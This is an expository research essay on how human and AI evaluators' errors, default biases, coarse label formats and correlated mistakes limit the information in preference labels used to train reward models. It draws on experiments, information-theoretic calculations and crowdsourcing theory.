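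Attention also varied greatly between tasks. Participants fixed the defect in 75% of cases on the billing task and 8% on another. The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their earlier programs had performed, although practice may explain part of the increase. Overseeing a coding agent differs from labelling preferences, so these rates don't transfer directly to RLHF data.

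Experts miss planted errors too. In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings.

When the truth is known, such figures allow a rough separation of default from attention. Let R be the log-odds that evaluators accept a correct output and W the log-odds that they accept a wrong one. If correct outputs are as far above neutral as wrong ones are below, and β is the same for both, then

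η = (R + W)/2 and βΔ = (R − W)/2.

The experts accepted 90% of the correct ratings and 56% of the wrong ones, which gives a default of 1.2 towards acceptance and a signal βΔ of 1.0. These figures are approximate because they average over easy and hard items, but the default is at least as large as the signal. The calculation can't separate β from Δ without an independent measure of how bad the errors were.

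### Does assistance make evaluators more accurate?

Developers could try to raise β by helping evaluators. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple kinds of help. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model, and answered again. The model's first answers were right for three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually right. Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both options.

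Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its first answer. Participants who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the test for a benefit from the arguments wasn't significant. In an exploratory analysis, those who read both arguments did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong.

The participants added little, which the overall accuracy does not show. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong, which implies that they agreed with the model in about 82% of the cases where it was right. By the formulas above, the default towards the model was about 1.0 and the signal about 0.5. The model was right 75% of the time, so whether it was right carries 0.81 bits of information. Knowing whether a participant sided with the model provides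 about 0.03 of those bits. Even that is partly luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's own messages during the conversation supported the right answer.

Favouring the model's answer by default is reasonable. Someone who knows only that a model is right 75% of the time should start with log-odds of 1.1 in its favour. But a developer who wants to use labels to correct the model gains almost nothing from evaluators who mostly repeat its answers.

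For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions useful, so better guidance might have helped more. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

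Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for those who saw only GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with the AI's answer acting as a strong default, which would pull both weak and strong evaluators towards the model's own accuracy.

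Experiments with debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a judge, have been more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63% to 70% after a debate. Among judges whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% when they heard a single AI adviser instead of a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit for human judges, but not for weaker AI judges.

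How much such results mean depends on the comparison. In several earlier debate experiments, the single adviser used for comparison had to argue for the wrong side half the time, so a judge who trusted it could do no better than chance. A real model usually argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and trusting it may work quite well. As of mid-2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such protocol than by hearing a modern frontier model defend its own choice. Their exploratory result on two-sided arguments suggests that debate may help most where the model is wrong. Labels could improve the model in those cases, but they count for little in overall accuracy.

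### Modelling the errors instead

Evaluators' errors follow patterns, and a developer who knows these patterns can allow for them. The workshop abstract *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

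This works well for defaults. If a developer knows that tidy formatting adds 1.5 to an answer's log-odds, the training program can subtract it. It works less well for inattention. If the developer knows that β is 0.1, the program can multiply the estimated difference by ten, but this also multiplies the random error by ten. If β is zero, the program can do no better than ignore the label.

The correction also needs information that the votes don't contain, because any pattern of defaults and multipliers can fit the votes. One source is a set of test questions with known answers. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct outputs and, as in the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, 41% of wrong ones. If half the outputs are correct, an approved output is correct 69% of the time. After RLHF, evaluators approved 65% of the wrong outputs, which would lower that figure to 58%. A developer who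 relied on the old test would overestimate how often approved outputs are correct, so developers have to repeat the test on outputs from the current model.

The test questions also have to be as hard as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Dissanayake and colleagues designed all their defects themselves and ran a pilot study, but nothing in the pilot indicated that success rates would range from 8% to 75%.

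Records of how evaluators worked are another source of information. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they left, while confidence barely differed between the two. Some of the extra time presumably went into making the repair. Xing likewise finds that response times in a visual task carry information about the size of a difference that single choices lack.

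A developer can also try to direct people's attention instead of estimating it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) do this in *Asking Smarter Questions* for robots that learn from people. Their model has a separate multiplier for each feature of a task, such as how close a robot carrying coffee gets to a person. The robot first uses a person's demonstrations to work out which features the person taught poorly. It then asks the person to compare two movements that differ in those features, and tells them what to focus on. In a user study, choosing questions this way and explaining them each improved what the robot learned, and doing both improved it further.

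The method needs demonstrations and a list of candidate features as well as votes. It also assumes that people attend to the features the robot names and ignore the rest. Each vote depends on the product of a feature's multiplier and its importance, so if people give a feature a tenth of the assumed attention, it will seem about a tenth as important as it is. The list must also include the relevant feature. In the paracetamol pair, a developer could tell annotators to check what each answer says about other medicines, but only if the developer already suspected an error there.

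## What is lost between the judgement and the recorded label?

An annotator who compares two answers usually knows how much better one is and why, but a form with two buttons records only which one they chose. In the paracetamol pair, one annotator may slightly prefer A's wording, while another may have found the false claim about sachets and concluded that B is dangerous. Both click A, and the training file contains the same entry for each.

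A label with k options carries at most log₂ k bits, because no variable with k possible values has more entropy than that. The maximum is 1 bit for a choice between two answers, 2.32 bits for a five-point scale and 2.58 bits for the six grades in NVIDIA's dataset. Labels reach this maximum only if annotators use every option equally often and always record the same judgement in the same way.

### How much a single click keeps

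Let V now be how much better A is than B, and let J be the annotator's estimate of that amount. Suppose both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation ρ. The judgement then holds

I(V;J) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

bits about the value. If the form records only which answer the annotator prefers, the label is the sign of J, and it carries

I(V;L) = 1 − E[h(Φ(ρV/√(1 − ρ²)))]

bits. Here V is in units of its standard deviation, Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and E is the average over all values of V. The quantity inside h is the chance that the annotator picks A for a given V.

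When the correlation between the judgement and the target value is 0.8, the judgement holds 0.74 bits of information about the value, and the judgement's sign alone holds 0.38 bits. The table also covers forms with four and six options, assuming that annotators use all the options equally often and make no slips.

| Correlation of judgement with value | Picks the better answer | Bits in the whole judgement | Two options | Four options | Six options |
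|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 1.68 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.36 |

Recording a judgement as a two-way choice discards 40% of the information in the weakest judgement, 48% in the middle one and 60% in the strongest. Recording accounts for a larger share of the loss when the judge is better.

Comparing full repairs leads to the same conclusion. A perfect judge's two-way choice would carry 1 bit about V. At a correlation of 0.5, perfect judging would therefore add 0.87 bits to the label, while recording the whole judgement would add only 0.08. At 0.95, perfect judging would add 0.32 bits and recording the whole judgement would add 1.00. The two repairs add the same amount at a correlation of 0.87, where the judgement carries exactly 1 bit about V and the annotator picks the better answer in five pairs out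 of six. Above that correlation, recording the whole judgement adds more information than perfect judging.

The strength of a preference is useful even to a developer who only wants to know which answer is better, because a strong preference is more likely to be right than a weak one. At a correlation of 0.8 between judgement and target, the two-way choice carries 0.27 bits of information about which answer is better, and the whole judgement carries 0.38. A form could also ask annotators how confident they are, but this helps only if confidence correlates with accuracy, which it barely did in the coding experiment.

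### When finer scales stop helping

Going from four options to six adds about 0.01 bits for the weakest judge in the table and nearly 0.2 bits for the strongest, so a finer scale helps most when the judgements are already good.

People also struggle to use very fine scales consistently. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, in which participants heard or tasted one stimulus at a time and identified it from a known set. They made almost no mistakes when the set was small, but as it grew, the information in their answers levelled off. The limit was about 2.5 bits for a tone's pitch and 1.9 bits for a solution's saltiness. It averaged 2.6 bits for stimuli that varied in one respect, equivalent to telling six or seven categories apart without error.

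Varying a second property raised the limit, but by less than that property's own limit. The limit was 2.5 bits for pitch alone, 2.3 for loudness alone, and 3.1 for the two together. If the same holds for judging text, two separate ratings should carry more information than one very fine rating, but less than the sum of what each could carry alone.

Later research on questionnaires suggests a similar number of options. Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people rate shops and restaurants on scales of 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. Reliability and validity improved up to about seven points, and answers tended to become less repeatable above ten. Both results suggest that NVIDIA's six grades are already close to the most one rating can usefully record, although neither concerns preferences between AI answers.

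Annotators may also leave some options largely unused. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask research questions, began with ratings from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through annotation, more than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s. A five-point label used this way has an entropy of at most 1.7 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five ratings were equally common. The questions may have been either good or bad, or the annotators may have treated the scale as a yes-or-no choice.

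### Ties and pairs of bad answers

A form that only lets annotators choose the better of two answers has no option for "these are equally good" or "both of these are bad", so an annotator who thinks so still has to pick one. To see how often this might matter, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from a widely used Anthropic dataset, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as added options. By majority vote, the three chose "both are bad" for a quarter of the pairs. In one of those pairs, both answers gave a user advice on burgling a neighbour's house.

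The sample is small and the annotators were colleagues, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is still useful as an example. Suppose annotators consider both answers bad in 25% of pairs and otherwise prefer each answer equally often. Their judgements then have an entropy of 1.56 bits. If they click at random when both answers are bad, a two-way label carries only 0.75 bits about those judgements, and nobody reading the file can tell the random clicks from real preferences. A third button for "both bad" would keep all 1.56 bits.

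Letting voters choose "both bad" doesn't help if the next step discards that information. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent "both bad" because it depends only on the difference between two scores, so lowering both by the same amount changes no prediction. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people compare browser games written by coding agents, lets voters choose "tie" or "both bad" but then counts either as half a win for each side. A vote on two excellent games can therefore have the same effect on the ratings as a vote on two broken ones.

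Many developers drop ties, which discards evidence that the two options compared are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among those where neither model won by much. Leaving out ties made the differences between closely matched models look larger.

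*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) casts more doubt on what ties reveal. In its three datasets, draws made up 30–40% of votes, yet rating systems predicted outcomes 1–3% better when they left the models' ratings unchanged after a draw. Voters were about 1.4 times as likely to declare a draw on very easy or highly objective questions. Two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France, so a draw on that question is poor evidence that the models are equally capable. But a reward model scores answers, and for that purpose the same draw correctly records that the two answers are equally good.

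### Merged criteria, unclear instructions and slips

In the paracetamol pair, A is more accurate, while B has better tone and layout. An annotator might judge these qualities separately but has to record a single choice between the two answers. Suppose accuracy and style are each equally likely to favour either answer, independently of each other. The two judgements together contain 2 bits of information, but a two-way label can hold at most 1 bit.

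Unclear instructions increase this loss. If half the annotators judge by accuracy and half by style, the label matches the accuracy verdict 75% of the time and carries 0.19 bits about it. If the form also recorded which criterion each person used, the label and that note together would carry 0.5 bits, because half the labels would be fully informative and a reader could ignore the rest. Separate boxes for accuracy and style would keep the full bit about accuracy. *RLBFF* (2025) partly does this by training on yes-or-no judgements about named principles, such as helpfulness.

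Disagreements about criteria appear to be common. When Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which their annotators agreed least, they attributed 29% of the cases to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds, as when two people both notice that an answer is unhelpful but only one considers it bad enough to reject. They attributed another 28% to questions that were a matter of taste or lacked context. The researchers inferred these causes from notes that the annotators wrote as they worked.

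They put only 2% of those cases down to plain mistakes, but mistakes do get into datasets. In one pair from the original data, a user who already liked the idea of board games asked for other activities to do on a date. The label marks an answer about board games as better than one suggesting dancing, hiking and cooking. The file doesn't show whether the original annotator misread the question or clicked the wrong button, and only the second would be a recording error.

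Even rare slips remove a significant amount of information. If annotators' judgements are evenly split between two answers, slips on 1% of clicks remove 0.08 bits per label, over a quarter of what is lost at the 5% rate in the earlier examples. The first percentage point removes the most because a reader who doesn't know which labels are wrong has to doubt all of them a little. On a graded scale, clicking the neighbouring option does less harm, but an annotator who mixes up the two ends records a strong preference for the wrong answer.

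### Minority votes and written reasons

Merging several people's votes into one label can correct individual errors, but it also hides how divided they were. Suppose five annotators compare answers A and B, and each independently picks the better one 80% of the time. The number of votes for A carries 0.76 bits about which answer is better, while the majority's choice carries 0.68, so merging loses 0.08 bits per pair. The loss could matter much more if the target is the share of people who hold some opinion, because a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label for quite different shares.

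A vote count also records every dissent the same way, whatever the reason for it. In the paracetamol example, a published 4–1 split would show that one person disagreed, but only their written reason could show that they had found a false claim.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, uses the grades and justifications in NVIDIA's data to estimate how much information such reasons contain. The researchers had a simple statistical model predict the size of each grade (1, 2 or 3), first from the preferred answer alone and then from the preferred answer and the text of the justification. Adding the text gave an extra 0.89 bits of information about the size of the grade, out of a possible 1.58. The gain vanished when the researchers shuffled the justifications between annotators.

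Annotators may simply repeat the grade in their reasons, for example by writing "much better", so the 0.89 bits isn't necessarily information about which answer is really better. The survey also finds that reasons and grades add little to a single person's two-way choice when predicting the majority's preference. But that preference is itself recorded as a two-way label, so this test can't measure any information in the reasons and grades that the majority label leaves out.

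### Inferring strength from behaviour

Developers might recover some of the missing strength without asking annotators for anything more. Xing tests one possibility on an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The second figure is low mostly because the experiment made either bar equally likely to be the closer one at every size of difference, so people chose each bar about half the time whatever the size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, with people taking 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. That is a small part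 of the up to 2 bits needed to identify which of the four possible sizes was shown.

Xing also found that each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real difference. People may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it, so this doesn't show that looking changes the choice.

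The result is limited because the task was perceptual. Comparing two angles takes a second or two, while the time spent comparing two long answers also depends on their length and the person's reading speed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by some indicator of preference strength, usually within one annotator's work, and trains a reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. In simulations where faster responses indicated stronger preferences, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset of crowdworkers' preferences between AI answers, it gained nothing from response times. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotators' other work hid any link between response time and preference strength, since they also had to rate strength, fill in categories and write justifications.

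### Comparing formats in training

Kaufmann and colleagues tested two other indicators of preference strength on the same data. MultiPref has four annotations for each pair, and using the agreement among them raised the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over binary training. Training with this agreement also matched binary training's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators had also marked each preference as slight or clear, but using these ratings added only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.41). The best indicator was therefore the agreement among annotators, which a majority label discards. Measuring it requires several people to judge every pair.

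The level of agreement on a preference doesn't always show how strong the preference is. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would prefer sound medical advice to advice they recognised as dangerous. The votes would look the same even though the second difference matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this contrast in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that Bradley–Terry training can't reliably recover importance from vote shares. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so there is no vote share to observe.

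They also prove that no training method can always find the best model from binary labels alone. Suppose one model answers a question about paracetamol better, and another answers a question about a holiday better. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the holiday. Their binary labels are identical, so any given method picks the same model for both developers, and it is the wrong model for one of them. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice.

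To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. In the first test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model that annotators preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on binary labels.

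A larger experiment fine-tuned a language model on each kind of label and then tested it on pairs held back from training:

| Measure | Binary labels | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs with a substantive difference | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
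| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because the stated amounts shifted the model's successes from style towards differences people valued more. But neither model did much better than chance on the first measure, and both lost almost every comparison with GPT-4. The annotators also never had to pay the amounts they stated. In a simulation where another reward model supplied exact amounts, training on those amounts achieved about 50% more reward than training on their signs alone. The advantage would probably be smaller with real annotators, who can't supply exact amounts.

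These results conflict less than they seem to with the 0.6-point gain from stated strength in MultiPref, whose annotators could choose between only two levels of strength. The amounts barely changed how often the model favoured the right answer. They helped mainly when errors were weighted by importance, so a developer who checks only the share of correct choices could easily miss the benefit.

Written feedback can also help train reward models that critique two answers before choosing one. If such a model is rewarded only for choosing the correct answer, it can earn the reward by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore reward the model for writing critiques that resemble human ones. They report that it outperforms models trained on choices alone across several benchmarks. Resemblance is an imperfect measure of sound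 reasoning, because a model could lose reward for mentioning the sachets if the human critic overlooked them.

Cost limits this approach. *EnGRICH* (2026) assumes that only a small part of a dataset will have human critiques. It tries to learn from them which points a good critique should cover, so that it can train on the remaining pairs, which have only a recorded preference.

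## Which losses can more labels repair?

Extra labels help to the extent that their errors differ. In the earlier example, the annotator picks the wrong answer 15% of the time and the recording step reverses 5% of picks, so one label is wrong 18.5% of the time and carries 0.31 bits about which answer is better. The value of a second and third label for the same pair depends on who supplies them.

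### Asking again

Suppose the developer sends the pair back to the same annotator, who has a fixed opinion about it. Each click has its own 5% chance of a slip, so the majority becomes a more reliable record of that opinion as more clicks are collected. But the labels depend on V only through that one judgement, so by the data processing inequality they can't carry more than the 0.39 bits it contains about V. Three clicks already carry 0.38 bits. This figure assumes that errors are independent across clicks, but a script that swaps two columns will swap them for all three.

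Now suppose that different annotators label the pair and make their errors independently. The majority of three labels is wrong if two or all three of them are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.185² × 0.815 + 0.185³ = 0.090.

Nine labels bring the error down to 1.4%, and further labels drive it towards zero.

Annotators can also share a mistake. Suppose that in 10% of pairs something such as a confident tone makes the worse answer look better to everyone, and that nothing identifies these pairs. All the annotators judge by appearance, and each misreads it 6.25% of the time, which keeps the individual error rate at 15%. Information about the value now reaches the judgements only through the appearance, which is a binary symmetric stage with a 10% error rate. However many people vote, their labels carry at most 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, and no way of combining them can bring the error rate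 below 10%.

Each cell below gives the majority's error rate and the information in the full vote count.

| Labels per pair | One annotator with a fixed opinion | Independent annotators | Annotators who share errors on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5%, 0.31 bits | 18.5%, 0.31 bits | 18.5%, 0.31 bits |
| 3 | 15.5%, 0.38 bits | 9.0%, 0.64 bits | 12.5%, 0.46 bits |
| 9 | 15.0%, 0.39 bits | 1.4%, 0.94 bits | 10.1%, 0.53 bits |
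| No limit | 15%, 0.39 bits | 0%, 1 bit | 10%, 0.53 bits |

The top row, the error rate of single labels, is the same in every column. A developer with only one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, therefore can't use that rate to tell how much additional labels would help.

### The effective number of judges

Most groups of annotators fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement. Suppose n judges each estimate how much better A is than B. Their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

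[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of ρ = 0.25, ten judges are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.9. As the number of judges n grows, the equivalent number of independent judges m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds four.

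Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low" and that the value of each added source can fall rapidly. If the errors are normal and every judge has the same precision and the same correlation with every other, the plain average is the best way to combine their judgements, so the limit of 1/ρ also applies to more complex methods.

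Researchers also apply the formula to votes. They score each label 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate these scores across items. In the example, the correlation is 0.68 for the annotator with a fixed opinion and 0.37 for the annotators who share errors, which gives limits of 1.5 and 2.7 judges. These limits describe how precisely the votes measure an average error rate, not how often the majority is right.

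Suppose labels are always right on 52% of pairs and wrong 39% of the time on the rest, with errors that are independent within each pair. The correlation across pairs is about 0.25, because two annotators tend to fail on the same hard pairs. By the formula, a crowd of any size is worth no more than about four independent judges. Yet the majority vote of a large enough crowd would be right on every pair, since 61% of labels are correct even on the hard ones. If the error rate on the hard pairs were 55%, a large crowd's majority vote would be wrong on all of them. A majority vote fails when most annotators err on the same pair, which an average correlation doesn't measure.

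### Random flips and errors that follow content

A reward model fits one set of parameters to many pairs, so errors can also average out across pairs. Labels on new pairs can therefore help even when they come from the annotator with fixed opinions, provided that annotator's mistakes vary haphazardly from pair to pair.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out when random errors change what a model should predict. Let p be the probability that the correct label for some kind of input is "A". Let a be the chance that the process flips a correct A, and b the chance that it flips a correct B. The recorded label is then A with probability

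p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p.

If both flip rates are 18.5%, this is 0.185 + 0.63p, which exceeds one half exactly when p does. The more likely recorded label is therefore also the more likely correct label, so enough noisy labels lead to the same choices as clean ones. But learning is slower with noisy labels. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound for a suitably corrected training penalty, the main error term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.59 here. Errors in such bounds typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting this factor takes about 2.5 times as many labels.

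When labels are equally likely to be flipped in either direction, a reward model still learns which answer people prefer, but not by how much. Suppose answer A's score should exceed B's by 2, so that 88% of people would choose A. After the flips, 74% of labels favour A, and a model trained in the ordinary way learns a gap of 1.05. More labels make that estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 2.

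Unequal flip rates can change which answers a model flags. If annotators miss 30% of dangerous answers and never flag a safe one, a model trained on their labels should predict a flag only when 0.7p exceeds 0.5, where p is the probability that the answer is dangerous. That requires p to be above about 71%. The model would pass an answer with a 65% chance of being dangerous, and more labels from the same annotators wouldn't change that. A developer who knows the flip rates can fix the problem by moving the threshold or by penalising missed flags more heavily. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that any noise their correction can handle increases the number of labels needed by a constant factor and leaves the rate of learning unchanged.

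One unequal error is easier to deal with in preference data. If annotators favour whichever answer comes first, they err more often when the better answer comes second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that when the preferred answer is equally likely to be in either position, this noise affects the training objective in the same way as flipping every label with the same probability, equal to the average of the two error rates. Shuffling the answers is therefore enough to turn position bias into an error that more labels can repair.

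Shuffling can't remove an error that depends on the content of an answer. The false paracetamol answer keeps its warm tone and tidy layout on either side of the screen. If most annotators choose it, a reward model trained on unlimited votes will score it higher, and will probably make the same error on similar pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating the chance of a flip from the content of the two answers, assuming that people's underlying preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. But Xing's result on defaults applies here too, so identifying which votes are flips requires information other than the votes.

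Experiments that add random noise to labels test only random mistakes, which are easier to repair than systematic ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training a reward model on HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, with some of the labels replaced at random. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three-quarters. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when all of them were random. This is good evidence that reward models tolerate random mistakes, but the experiment didn't test how a model would perform if a quarter of the labels all favoured the more confident answer.

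### Weighting annotators by agreement

If annotators differ in skill, giving each one an equal vote wastes information. The difficulty is to find out who is accurate without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and it works by repeated guessing:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error, judged against that guess.
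3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

If two answers are equally likely and an annotator errs with the same probability e whichever one is correct, that annotator's vote gets a weight of ln((1 − e)/e). The weight is 2.94 for someone who errs 5% of the time, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%. One careful annotator can therefore outvote three careless ones, whose weights add up to 2.54. An annotator who is wrong more than half the time gets a negative weight, so each of their votes counts towards the other answer.

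The error rates come entirely from agreement. For independent annotators, let c be 1 − 2e. The rate at which annotators 1 and 2 agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is then c₁c₂. Three annotators give three such products, and

c₁² = (c₁c₂ × c₁c₃) / c₂c₃.

If all three annotators do better than chance, this determines each one's accuracy without an answer key. But the first step of the derivation assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently. If annotators 2 and 3 agree because they make the same mistakes, the estimate of c₂c₃ is too high and the estimate of annotator 1's accuracy is too low.

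When all the annotators share an error, their votes alone cannot reveal it. In the example with errors on 10% of pairs, the labels match the appearance of a pair 89.4% of the time, with independent errors, which is exactly the pattern that independent labels with a 10.6% error rate would produce. Given enough votes, Dawid–Skene estimation will estimate that error rate and assign near certainty to its answer for each pair. But the true error rate of the labels is 18.5%, and the consensus is wrong on one pair in ten. If the people who miss the sachets keep missing similar errors, the method will also underestimate the accuracy of the annotator who checks. Test questions with known answers can expose these problems, because they compare labels with the truth instead of the consensus.

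### How many questions are enough?

Information theory can also give the smallest number of labels that any method would need. Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, treat each worker as a noisy channel, the questions as a code sent through these channels, and the analysis of the answers as decoding. A question may concern several items at once. For a large dataset with two equally likely labels and yes-or-no questions, their theorem says that the number of questions per item has to be at least

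(1 − h(target error)) / (information per answer).

The information per answer depends on whether the analyst knows the workers' skill. Suppose half of them err 5% of the time and half 32%, which averages 18.5%. An answer provides 1 − h(0.185) = 0.31 bits if the analyst doesn't know which workers are in which group, and 0.40 bits, the average of 0.71 and 0.10, if the analyst does. Reaching an error of 1% therefore takes at least 3.0 questions per item without knowledge of skill and at least 2.3 with it. That saving of nearly a quarter is the most that methods that estimate skill, such as Dawid–Skene, could achieve in this example.

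Majority voting would need 11 labels per item to get the error rate below 1%. The theorem's much lower figure relies on questions that each cover many items, so that workers' responses can be checked against one another. In principle, one question could ask whether the first answer is better in an odd number of a hundred pairs. The theorem assumes that people would respond to such questions as accurately as to simple ones, which they plainly wouldn't.

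Milder versions are practical. Lahouti and Hassibi study a scheme in which workers sort several pictures into groups. If picture 1 belongs with picture 2 and picture 2 with picture 3, then 1 must belong with 3, so the form can rule out contradictory answers. Ranking several answers similarly rules out contradictory preferences, because nobody can place A above B, B above C and C above A in one ranking.

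In this model, a big enough budget can make the error as small as the developer likes, because the workers are treated as independent channels. Lahouti and Hassibi justify this assumption by saying that different people know different things. The model doesn't cover a false belief that every worker holds.

The CEO problem, which Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan posed in 1996, concerns a limit on reporting instead. A chief executive wants to know a sequence of facts. Any number of agents observe it, each with independent errors, and send reports whose combined length can't exceed R bits per fact. If the agents could confer, a large enough group would work out nearly every fact and report each yes-or-no answer in one bit. But they can't, so each has to summarise a noisy observation without knowing what the others saw, and part of every report describes the agent's own errors. For any fixed R,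 some error remains in the executive's estimates even with infinitely many agents.

Raising R repairs this loss, though how quickly depends on the question. In the known results that Vempaty and Varshney (2014) compare in *The Non-Regular CEO Problem*, the error falls exponentially with R when the facts come from a fixed list of options, but for a quantity with a normal distribution, the mean squared error falls only as 1/R. Vempaty and Varshney prove a rate of 1/R² for certain quantities confined to a range, such as a probability that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Agents who are kept apart also need to report more than agents who cooperate fully. *The Price of Distributed* (2022) finds that this extra reporting typically grows in proportion to the number of agents.

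Recruiting from a larger pool of annotators is therefore no substitute for collecting more labels per pair. Three one-bit labels carry at most three bits of information, whether the developer draws them from 40 people or 40 million. Letting annotators confer would use those bits better but could also spread one person's mistake to the rest.

### How correlated are annotators' errors?

The best recent measurements are of language models, which developers often use as judges in place of people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested five small open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each, and counted each combination of model and prompt as one judge. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so by the formula the ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

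Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 of the pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Each model made only about 30 errors, so the correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). Using models from different companies didn't help much. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

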